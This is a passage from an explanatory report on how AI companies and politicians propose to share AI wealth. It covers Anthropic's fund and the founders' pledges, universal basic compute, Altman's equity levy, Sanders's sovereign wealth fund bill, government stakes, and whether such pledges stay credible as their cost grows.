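No developer, including OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 research, is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The main commitments of 2025 and 2026 involve shares instead. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant resembles a variant O'Keefe and colleagues described, in which a nonprofit receives shares once a company's market value passes a set level. Its threshold is probably lower, because a company earning a windfall of $1.2 trillion a year would be worth much more than OpenAI needs to be for the warrant to pay.

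Anthropic plans to dedicate 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion. Google similarly announced before its 2004 listing that it would give its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits, and it followed through in 2005.

Anthropic will own its fund outright, as a limited liability company, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, points out that this leaves decisions with Anthropic and makes transparency voluntary. The fund is also exempt from the minimum payout that applies to private foundations. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities, won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving, and might use the fund to make direct payments to groups whose jobs AI affects. But Anthropic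 gives nothing away by moving shares to its own subsidiary, so the public gains only when the fund pays somebody outside the company.

Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public. That would be about $9 per person worldwide, or about $220 per American, and Anthropic would no longer make the decision.

### The Anthropic founders' 80 percent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI that the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help prevent it (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

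Anthropic repeated the pledge in its listing documents in October, but limited it to 80 percent of each founder's Anthropic equity, according to 世界新聞網's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language report that draws on Fortune. The January wording, "wealth", is broader. If a founder sold shares and used the money to start another successful company, it would clearly cover the new fortune, but the October wording might not.

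KSL puts the pledge at $112 billion, based on Anthropic's IPO price. 世界新聞網 gives about $150 billion, apparently because the share price then rose. Even the lower figure exceeds the Gates Foundation's endowment. At that figure, if the founders hold equal stakes, each would still keep about $4 billion, more than the $3.7 billion Forbes estimated each was worth in January.

None of this money is legally committed yet. The listing documents describe the pledge as voluntary and revocable, set no date and name no recipients. The founders may give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor can't take the money back but can recommend where it goes, usually without a deadline. A founder could therefore fulfill the pledge by paying into such a fund years before any of the money reached a hospital or a laboratory.

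The founders will choose the causes. Many of them, like many of Anthropic's staff, have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most measurable good and favors causes such as global health and AI safety. If they follow that approach, they may send a larger share of their money to poor countries than the OpenAI Foundation has so far. Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to change their programs to suit whoever has money, so other causes could suffer. At least one co-founder planned to start donating within weeks of the listing.

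The founders can promise only what they own, so the pledge doesn't oblige Anthropic to share its profits, lower its prices or widen access. If a charity sells its donated shares, the buyer has no obligation to the public. The pledged shares are only about 7.5 percent of the company ($112 billion out of $1.5 trillion), and nearly all the rest belong to people who have made no such promise.

A trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and special stock gives the founders 50.1 percent of shareholders' votes. A founder can give away up to 98 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and still help decide how to cast those votes.

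The founders could make their promise firmer. Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge, for example, make a binding commitment to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their shares. AI may soon change which causes most need money, which is a decent argument for waiting, but a founder could put the shares in a donor-advised fund now and choose the causes later.

### Anthropic's staff donations

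Anthropic's employees have pledged to give charities shares that could be worth billions of dollars, and the company has said it will match the pledges. Under an early version of the scheme, new employees could reportedly pledge up to half their equity, and Anthropic would add three times as much. A $5 million pledge would have sent $20 million to charity.

Under the matching scheme, unlike the founders' pledge, Anthropic itself contributes, so all its shareholders bear the cost. The scheme may also be harder to undo, because employees can't take back shares they have already moved into donor-advised funds, and those who pledged because of the match might have a contractual right to it. Anthropic doesn't choose the causes, except through any limits it sets on which organizations qualify.

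Anthropic says its fund, the founders' pledges and the staff scheme together cover roughly a fifth of its shares. The fund and the founders account for about 12.5 percent, so staff donations and the match presumably make up about 7 percent. The total is close to the OpenAI Foundation's share of OpenAI. But the Foundation already owns its shares, whereas much of Anthropic's fifth still belongs to individuals who could change their minds.

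Most of the money will also take time to arrive. Many employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended charitable giving. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, cautions that such intentions are hard to turn into useful projects.

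### Altman and the Giving Pledge

Sam Altman joined the Giving Pledge in May 2024, promising to donate more than half of his fortune (Pollard, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins the ranks of Warren Buffett*). Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the pledge in 2010 to encourage billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Members choose their own causes, and the pledge is not legally binding.

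The Giving Pledge's record is mixed. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, found that the original American members' combined wealth had grown by 283 percent in 15 years, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Much of their giving had gone to private foundations, which may hold the money for a long time. This doesn't prove that members will break their pledge, since many are still alive and may give later. More worrying, the institute found that only eight of the 22 members who had died had given away at least half of their wealth, including bequests.

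Altman's pledge has little connection to OpenAI's profits because he reportedly took no shares in the recapitalization. It mainly covers his other investments. If OpenAI gave him 1 percent of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion, his pledge would commit him to donate at least another $4.3 billion, but it would not commit OpenAI's other shareholders to donate anything.

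## Universal basic compute and public ownership of AI companies

Money from grants and pledges reaches the public only after a donor has chosen who gets it. Sam Altman has suggested skipping that choice by giving everyone a share of the computing capacity that runs an advanced AI model. He calls this universal basic compute, after universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody with few or no conditions. Altman, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump have also each raised the idea of the public owning part of the AI companies.

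### A slice of GPT-7

Altman floated universal basic compute on the podcast *All-In* in May 2024. While discussing basic income, he wondered whether everybody might instead get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. He said people could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research, and would own part of the productivity rather than receive dollars.

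Altman had already funded a large trial that gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, according to Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. The recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent more on health care and education, but their well-being improved only briefly. Altman did not cite these results on the podcast. He said only that money might solve some problems but not all of them.

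He never went into further detail, as TechSpot noted, and the idea leaves a great deal open:

- The unit could be hours on a chip, a quantity of text from the model, or a percentage of all available capacity.
- The supplier would presumably be OpenAI, since GPT is its product, but OpenAI rents much of its computing from other companies.
- OpenAI's shareholders would pay if the company gave the capacity away. Taxpayers would pay if the government bought it, and OpenAI would then gain an enormous guaranteed customer.
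- "Everybody" could mean every person on Earth, every adult, every American or everyone with a ChatGPT account. Somebody would also have to stop people from claiming twice.
- Each person's slice could stay the same size or grow as companies build more data centers.

### Dividing the chips among eight billion people

Suppose that 10 million advanced AI chips run all year without a break. They would provide 87.6 billion hours of computing, or just under 11 hours for each of eight billion people if divided equally. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, each person's share would be worth about $22 a year. The number of chips and the price are round assumptions. With five times as many chips at the same price, each share would be worth about $110.

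In this example, the public gets every chip, which would leave none for businesses, paying customers or training new models. If the public got a tenth of the capacity, each person's share would be worth $2.19 a year.

Now suppose the rental price halves and total capacity doubles every year. The table compares a fixed allowance of 11 hours with a fixed percentage of total capacity.

| | Now | After 3 years | After 5 years |
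|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $2.00 | $0.25 | $0.06 |
| Resale value of a fixed 11 hours | $22 | $2.74 | $0.68 |
| Hours from a fixed percentage of capacity | 11 | 88 | 350 |
| Resale value of those hours | $22 | $22 | $22 |

The fixed allowance loses 97 percent of its resale value in five years. The percentage share of capacity keeps its value only because capacity doubles each year, which exactly offsets the falling price. If capacity grew by half each year instead, the share would be worth about $5 after five years.

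People who use their computing instead of selling it do much better. If a chip produces 500 words a second, 11 hours yield almost 20 million words, or about 54,000 words a day for a year. That is far more than most people want from a chatbot, though an AI agent working on software could use it up. As chips and models improve, the same 11 hours would produce more and better work, even as their resale price collapsed.

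Altman wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", as he told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). If he succeeds, anyone who hoped to live on selling a share of compute will earn almost nothing from it, and those who want to use AI will hardly need a free allowance. He might reply that AI will make other goods cheap too. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects a "forever deflationary world", where a small sum would buy much more than it does today. But rent depends partly on the price of land, and AI can't make more land.

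### Compute compared with cash

Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute. Altman's version partly answers this by allowing resale. But a farmer without an internet connection would still need to find a buyer, would probably lose part of the price to a middleman, and would risk a fall in prices before the sale. The most likely buyers are technology companies that would have rented the chips anyway. Since the farmer would end up with a small cash payment, giving out $22 in cash directly would be simpler.

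Cash is also at least as good for keen users of AI, as long as they can buy compute at the market price. The best case for a compute allowance is that sometimes they can't. OpenAI has told its staff that it will sometimes build for paying customers first, and a company may cut back its free service when chips are short. A guaranteed allowance would protect people whom richer customers could outbid. This is a good argument for a minimum level of access, but a weaker one for replacing wages with compute.

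A compute allowance also leaves people more dependent on the supplier. OpenAI could retire the model, restrict its uses, ban resale or go bankrupt. Weeks sees the choice as one between being a citizen, who can vote to change a public program, and being a customer. One Slashdot commenter compared Altman's interest in the idea to farm lobbies' enthusiasm for welfare programs that buy their products. A government could reduce these problems by issuing vouchers that worked with any AI provider, but it would have to raise the money to redeem them, as it would for cash payments.

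### Whether a slice would count as capital

Altman's claim that recipients would own part of the productivity is the most ambitious part of his suggestion. Capital keeps producing income, and its owner can use or sell it. Universal basic compute looks more like free electricity. A household that gets it every month doesn't own part of the power station, because the household has no claim on the station's profits and no say in how the company runs it.

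Suppose OpenAI pays $2 to run a chip for an hour and sells the model's output from that hour for $5. If a slice is only time on the chip, its holder can resell it for about $2. The other $3, which customers pay because the model is good, stays with OpenAI and goes toward research or profit. If the slice includes the right to resell the model's output, the holder might get nearly $5, but OpenAI would be competing with eight billion small resellers of its own product.

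Chips also wear out, and somebody has to pay for replacements. Shareholders can benefit when a company reinvests its profits in more chips. Holders of a compute allowance would benefit only if the allowance's terms gave them a percentage of the new capacity.

A law or contract could make the allowance much more like capital by giving each person a permanent percentage of a company's capacity, access to its best model and the right to sue for both. But if people could sell this right, many poor people would probably sell early, and ownership would become concentrated again. Altman addressed this problem in an earlier plan by proposing to forbid people from selling or borrowing against their future payments.

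### The 2021 plan for a yearly levy

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed a much more detailed plan than universal basic compute. He argued that AI would shift power from labor to capital, so the United States should tax capital and make every citizen an owner. Each year, companies above a certain valuation, whether or not they make AI, would give shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value to an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of money and shares.

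Altman estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year within a decade. His calculation goes as follows:

1. US companies are worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Both double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion.
2. The new taxes reduce those values by 15 percent, to $136 trillion.
3. At 2.5 percent, the fund collects $3.4 trillion a year.
4. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each.

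About $5,100 of the $13,600 comes from land, and much of the rest comes from companies that don't develop AI. At its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would contribute shares worth $21.3 billion a year, or about $85 per adult. The $21.3 billion is roughly 20 times what the OpenAI Foundation has approved in grants this year.

Altman chose a levy in shares because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them abroad. The levy would also reach companies that a windfall clause misses, because a company can issue new shares even while losing money. The new shares would slightly reduce existing owners' stake each year, leaving them with less than half the company after 28 years.

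The essay answers several objections sensibly. To stop companies from moving abroad, the tax would depend partly on how much of their revenue came from America. Private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could let the tax they owed build up for a limited time until they listed their shares. A constitutional amendment would limit the rate, so that voters couldn't keep raising it.

But the full rate would apply only after the US economy had grown by 50 percent from the day the law passed. Altman noted that the previous 50 percent of growth had taken 13 years. The trigger is easy to check, unlike the arrival of AGI, but the full levy could be many years away if AI replaced many workers and enriched a few owners without much overall growth.

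### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on 6 April 2026, recommends a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

OpenAI's paper doesn't specify where the fund's first money or shares would come from, though this is the most important detail. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to "seed" the fund. Gardels, who is sympathetic, suggests using the 2.5 percent levy from Altman's essay.

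Who pays for a public stake in an AI company depends on whether the government buys the shares or receives them as a donation. If the government bought $40 billion of OpenAI's stock at the market price, taxpayers would provide the money and the company's owners would give up almost nothing. If OpenAI donated the same shares, its owners would bear the whole cost. OpenAI could support either version and describe it as sharing the gains.

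Tech Policy Press criticized the fund's "vague mechanisms". Futurism objected that the fund would tie the public's well-being to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. Spreading the investments widely, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce that risk, but citizens would get less of the gains if a handful of AI developers captured most of them.

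Others doubt OpenAI's motives. Weeks points out that its president, Greg Brockman, funds a political group that opposes state AI safety laws. Weeks also quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who argues that technology leaders are pushing for smaller government while proposing programs that only a strong state could run. A company can support a national wealth fund and dislike state safety rules without contradicting itself. But Stiglitz is right that the fund would need a government able to tax, invest and resist lobbying, and OpenAI's political spending matters more to whether the government can do those things than its policy papers do.

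OpenAI has described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the OpenAI post that introduced the paper, promised research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI received more than 400 responses, and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects that August. OpenAI has therefore kept its promise to fund research on such ideas.

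Altman's emphasis seemed to change a few weeks after the paper. In an interview on 30 April, he said he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he still thought cash could be useful, but wanted people to have a common interest in "shared gains". He now favored collective ownership, "in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him.

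This was a smaller change in Altman's position than the headlines implied, since he had argued in a 2021 essay that the best way to improve capitalism was to make everyone an owner. His latest version is much less specific than the essay. It omits the 2.5 percent tax rate, the list of taxpayers and the estimate of what people would get.

### Talks on a 5 percent government stake

OpenAI has also discussed voluntarily giving shares to the US government. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* relays a CNBC report that Altman first proposed the idea to the administration in 2025. In early July 2026 the Financial Times put the proposed stake at 5 percent, and a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar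 stakes.

At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. At the $1.25 trillion valuation the company has recently been seeking, the stake would be worth about $184 per person. Both are one-time amounts on paper, and OpenAI isn't paying dividends.

Officials have disagreed about what to do with such shares. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put them in "Trump accounts", which are investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund.

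The U.S. government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the obvious precedent. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the company, without a board seat. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 percent, a paper gain of roughly $35 billion, or about $100 per American. But Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, points out that income from such holdings goes back to the government without being set aside for any specific purpose. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

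The Intel deal also relied on an existing law, the CHIPS Act, while Axios reports that a deal with AI developers would probably need Congress to pass a new one. In the autumn Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. No deal with either company appears to have followed.

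### Sanders's 50 percent

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including companies that reach that size later. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

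Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per American, so the arithmetic is correct. But the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable.

To pay the fund an annual dividend of 5 percent of the value of its shares, a company would have to pay all its other shareholders at the same rate. For OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, that would total $42.6 billion a year, not far below its entire revenue of about $50 billion. Profitable companies could pay something, but big technology companies usually pay dividends of less than 1 percent of their market value. If the whole fund earned 1 percent, each American would get about $206 a year.

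Sanders also told the AP that taxpayers wouldn't lose money if an AI bubble burst (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). The government would not have paid for the shares, but if their value halved, the target for yearly payments would halve too, which would hurt households that had come to rely on the money.

Sanders wants public control of AI companies as well as money. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, no more than four could belong to one party, and they would include specialists in labor, AI safety and privacy. The tax would take half of all equity interests in exact proportion. At OpenAI, that might include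 half of the special stock the Foundation uses to appoint the directors, and the summary has no rule for settling a tie between the Foundation and the fund.

Critics in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) argue that the bill would weaken American companies and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved overseas if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same, but it wouldn't cover a new company founded in another country. The threshold is also abrupt. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $200 million its owners would lose half the company. Investors would expect this and pay less for shares in any promising AI start-up.

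Sanders cites Norway's oil fund as a model, but TAG24 notes that the fund holds at most 10 percent of any public company. Alaska's fund, another of his models, has paid residents a dividend since 1982, which Schena puts at $1,200 this year. The fund holds $91 billion for about 740,000 people, or roughly $123,000 each. Matching that amount per person nationwide would take about $42 trillion, six times what Sanders hopes to collect. Alaska also built its fund from oil revenue over 50 years and invested it broadly, whereas the AI fund would depend on one young industry.

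The bill has almost no chance of passing the current Congress, but Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk, who has not proposed any public shareholding, wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. Weeks explains that Musk expects AI to make the economy so productive that scarcity disappears and everyone can live well.

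Musk has not said how much a high income would be. At $60,000 a year for each of 250 million adults, it would cost $15 trillion a year. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. The checks are therefore impossible in today's economy but might be affordable in the one Musk expects. Even then, the government would need a way to collect the money from the machines' owners. Musk, who owns many of the machines, has not proposed a tax or any other way to do this.

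### What the plans would take from OpenAI

None of these plans currently requires whoever proposed it to give the public any money, shares or computing capacity. The table shows what OpenAI would give up under each plan at the $852 billion valuation, and what would have to happen first.

| Plan | What OpenAI would give | Value per American | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute | an unspecified amount of computing | unknown | a contract with a named supplier, or a law |
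| Altman's 2021 levy | 2.5 percent of its value in shares every year | $63 a year | an act of Congress |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | unspecified | unknown | a law that creates the fund and a decision on who seeds it |
| US government stake | 5 percent of its shares, once | $125 | a signed agreement and probably an act of Congress |
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent of its shares, once | about $1,250 | an act of Congress |
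| Musk's high income | unspecified taxes, if any | unknown | an act of Congress that sets the amount and the funding |

OpenAI could make a firmer promise before Congress acts by signing a contract to give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund if a law creates one by, say, 2030. The contract would cost OpenAI nothing if Congress never acted, but it would show that the company was prepared to pay for its own proposal.

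### Whether a stake would weaken regulation

A government that owns part of OpenAI has a financial reason to let the company release its models. When the 5 percent figure became public in July, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. Prospect suggests that such a fund could be used to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe".

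The conflict grows with the size of the public's stake. If a regulator were considering a safety delay that would cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a public fund with 5 percent of the shares would stand to lose about $4.3 billion, or $12.50 per American. With half the shares, it would stand to lose $42.6 billion, or $125 per American. Sanders's plan would give the public far more power to stop a dangerous model, but would also greatly increase the money it would lose by doing so. His commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency while under pressure to maintain the yearly payments.

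Sanders would reply that the public currently has no power over these decisions. Seven commissioners with half the votes could block a reckless plan, and they would answer to voters, at least indirectly. This is a fair point, but the government can already restrict a dangerous product by law without owning the company that makes it.

A better defense of a small stake is that the government already has a large financial interest in every profitable company through the 21 percent federal tax on corporate profits. Few people think this prevents it from regulating banks or drug companies. A nonvoting stake of 5 percent in every leading developer would add to that interest without fundamentally changing it. Axios quotes an executive at a rival computing network who complains that a government holding would give one company an official endorsement. Equal stakes would answer that complaint, but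 the government would still be tempted to favor the whole industry, or to favor American developers over foreign ones.

Congress could reduce the conflict further by putting the shares in an independent fund whose managers had no contact with AI regulators. The worst arrangement would be a stake that the White House negotiated and controlled while also deciding which models the company could release, and the talks took place in a situation close to that.

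A tax would raise money without making the government a shareholder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, according to Roll Call. But a tax on profits collects nothing from a company that loses money while its owners grow rich, which is the best reason to take shares. Altman's levy seems to combine taxation and share ownership fairly well, because the law would set the rate in advance and citizens would receive some of the shares directly, leaving an administration less to bargain over.

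### A national stake in a promise to humanity

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but people outside the United States would get nothing directly from any of these ownership plans. Altman's 2021 plan covers only adult citizens, so it also excludes children and the country's many foreign residents.

Giving the US government a stake in OpenAI could take money from people in other countries. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5 percent of the company, existing shareholders would bear the cost in proportion to their holdings. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a fifth of the company, so roughly $9 billion would pass from a charity meant to benefit all of humanity to the citizens of one rich country.

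Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI companies built their models on the collective knowledge of humanity and so owe the public. Brazilian novelists and Indian programmers contributed to that knowledge too, so his argument supports paying the whole world, not only Americans. Split among eight billion people, the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for would come to about $44 each a year. Few Americans would miss that amount, but it would mean a lot to someone living on $2 a day.

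The usual reply is that Congress represents Americans and can tax American companies, while no world government exists to do the same for everybody. A national fund is at least possible, and other countries can create their own. Schena writes that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to do so. But these governments generally have to buy their shares, and a poor country such as Malawi can't afford many. It could tax AI companies' sales to its citizens, though it would collect little if they mostly used the free version.

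The Decoder notes that OpenAI's April paper focuses on the United States but acknowledges that solutions must eventually be global. The OpenAI Foundation is also studying wealth funds and access to compute, which its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists among the options worth exploring. A US fund could reserve part of its payouts for people abroad, but American voters might not accept that.

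Universal basic compute has gaps, but it is the only idea here that Altman described as going to "everybody", and OpenAI could start it even in countries whose governments have no power over the company. The simplest version would guarantee everyone a modest, published amount of use of a good model each month. Free ChatGPT already provides something like this, but OpenAI can change the limits at any time.

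## Whether a pledge can hold as its cost grows

A promise is easy for a company to keep when it costs nothing, and harder when breaking it would be profitable. The promise is a credible commitment if the company will still keep it then, or if somebody can force it to. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example, building on work by the economist Thomas Schelling and others. Employees are more loyal to an employer that promises to keep them on even when layoffs would raise profits right away, but only if they believe the promise.

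OpenAI benefited in a similar way. In its early days, Greg Brockman offered ten AI researchers jobs at salaries far below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA specialist in nonprofit law, recounts this in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) and says the researchers liked the idea of an employer that would consider the good of all. OpenAI's promise therefore helped it hire people years before keeping the promise could cost anyone much money.

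### The argument that pledges will fail

A skeptic could set out the problem in four steps:

1. A pledge to share the gains from AGI costs little while AGI is remote and a great deal once it is near.
2. The people who would have to pay can change the pledge, or can withhold money, labor or computing power until the company changes it.
3. The people who would benefit live all over the world and have no vote in the company.
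4. The company will therefore loosen the pledge before it pays out.

Luigi Zingales, the Chicago finance professor who interviewed Chan Loui, came to much the same conclusion in April 2025. He said that charters, attorneys general, lawsuits and fiduciary duties "all crumble in front of billions of dollars".

A company's owners generally have more reason to drop a pledge as the company becomes more likely to build a hugely profitable AGI. Suppose the pledge would cost them $1 trillion if the company succeeded, and keeping it protects a reputation worth $20 billion to them. At a 1 percent chance of success, the pledge's expected cost is $10 billion, so it is worth keeping. At 30 percent, the expected cost is $300 billion, and they would gain by dropping it.

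But breaking a pledge can also become more expensive if someone else owns the right to the money. As the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps became more valuable, OpenAI owed it more for removing the caps, and eventually gave it shares worth $130 billion. That may have been too little, but a company that had only made the same promise on its website could have withdrawn it without paying anything.

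### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The clearest test of the second step came in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board, saying Altman had not been consistently candid with it. The board answered to no shareholders and had full legal authority to do so. Within days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

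*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the reversal to OpenAI's employees and Microsoft. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and about 90 percent of them signed a letter backing Altman, according to Obsolete. Microsoft promised jobs to all of them and was central to negotiating his return. It also supplied OpenAI's computing, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

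Many employees also had money at stake, because they were waiting to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital in a deal that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After the dismissal, outside investors started to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero.

OpenAI denies that employees acted for money. Its lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed the letter told Obsolete that this was a lie, that people had "millions of dollars on the line", and that they had discussed the share sale on Slack. The same person said many colleagues didn't really trust Altman but believed the company would not survive without him. Someone could sign for that reason without being greedy,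 because OpenAI could not benefit anyone if it collapsed.

The dispute showed that the board's legal power gave it little control when nearly all the staff could leave together and a rich partner would hire them. It was not about profit caps, so it isn't a case of investors breaking a promise to share gains. But a board that tried to give up a very profitable product for the public's benefit would also have to persuade its staff and partners.

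The Harvard chapter uses "superstakeholders" to mean employees and suppliers who own a large stake in future profits and provide something the company can't replace. It adapts amoral drift, a theory Zingales developed with the economist Oliver Hart. In a company with many small shareholders, each knows that one vote hardly matters, so even decent people may sell to a bidder who promises higher profits from harmful conduct. Boards then chase profit to avoid a takeover. OpenAI's design guarded fairly well against such shareholders, but it gave employees and Microsoft a financial interest in growth and the power to stop the work.

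### Investors' conditions

Investors could apply pressure without a public fight. Investors in OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if it missed their deadlines for restructuring, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. OpenAI itself wrote in a letter to California that the investments it had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

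In May 2025, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that everyone would get ordinary shares. SoftBank's finance chief told an earnings call that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed", and by the end of October SoftBank had approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. These investors may have cared more about uncapped returns than about control, or they may have thought the nonprofit's control had become too weak to worry about. Either way, OpenAI dropped the limit on investors' profits and kept the nonprofit control that they could tolerate.

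OpenAI says in its defense that it had little choice because many potential investors had declined to invest. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's letter attributes this to the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", not to nonprofit governance. OpenAI also pointed to its costs, noting that GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, and to its competitors, noting that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google up to $75 billion. It argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

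The letter doesn't name any investor who declined or say how much funding OpenAI lost. Obsolete points out that Bloomberg had reported the October 2024 round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than OpenAI wanted. Both accounts can be true, because some investors may turn down a deal that others are eager to join, and those who joined had the promise of a new structure.

A month before the letter, Zingales argued that a 100-fold cap was too high to be the real obstacle for investors, and inferred that they wanted control. He thought nonprofit control limits profits only when the most profitable choice is bad for humanity, which is when the public needs that control most. His argument was a good reply to OpenAI's plan at the time, which would have ended nonprofit control. It fits the final deal less well because, once the caps were gone, investors accepted a nonprofit that could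 still appoint the board.

OpenAI's later fundraising supports its claim that ordinary shares helped it raise capital. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, cites an estimate that OpenAI attracted over $20 billion under the capped structure. It raised $122 billion in a single round in early 2026. The AI boom and OpenAI's own growth explain some of that difference, but investors seem very unlikely to have supplied that much under caps on their returns low enough to leave much for the public.

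Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, goes further and argues that people overrate these structures. Profit caps are easy to bypass, especially for an investor that can profit in other ways, as Microsoft could through its cloud business. Badly designed structures may also drive away the money and talent that responsible AI development needs. If Weiss is right, the public lost less from the end of the caps than critics think. But a company that needs $100 billion from a few investors can't easily keep terms they dislike, so OpenAI's best defense is also good evidence for the skeptic's second step.

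### What regulators saved

The skeptic's third step leaves out officials who can act for people without a vote. OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control would have left a charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain. Delaware's attorney general then told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit that her office was investigating the plan, and California's attorney general demanded documents. After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the decision but said it would have looked principled if OpenAI had made it in December.

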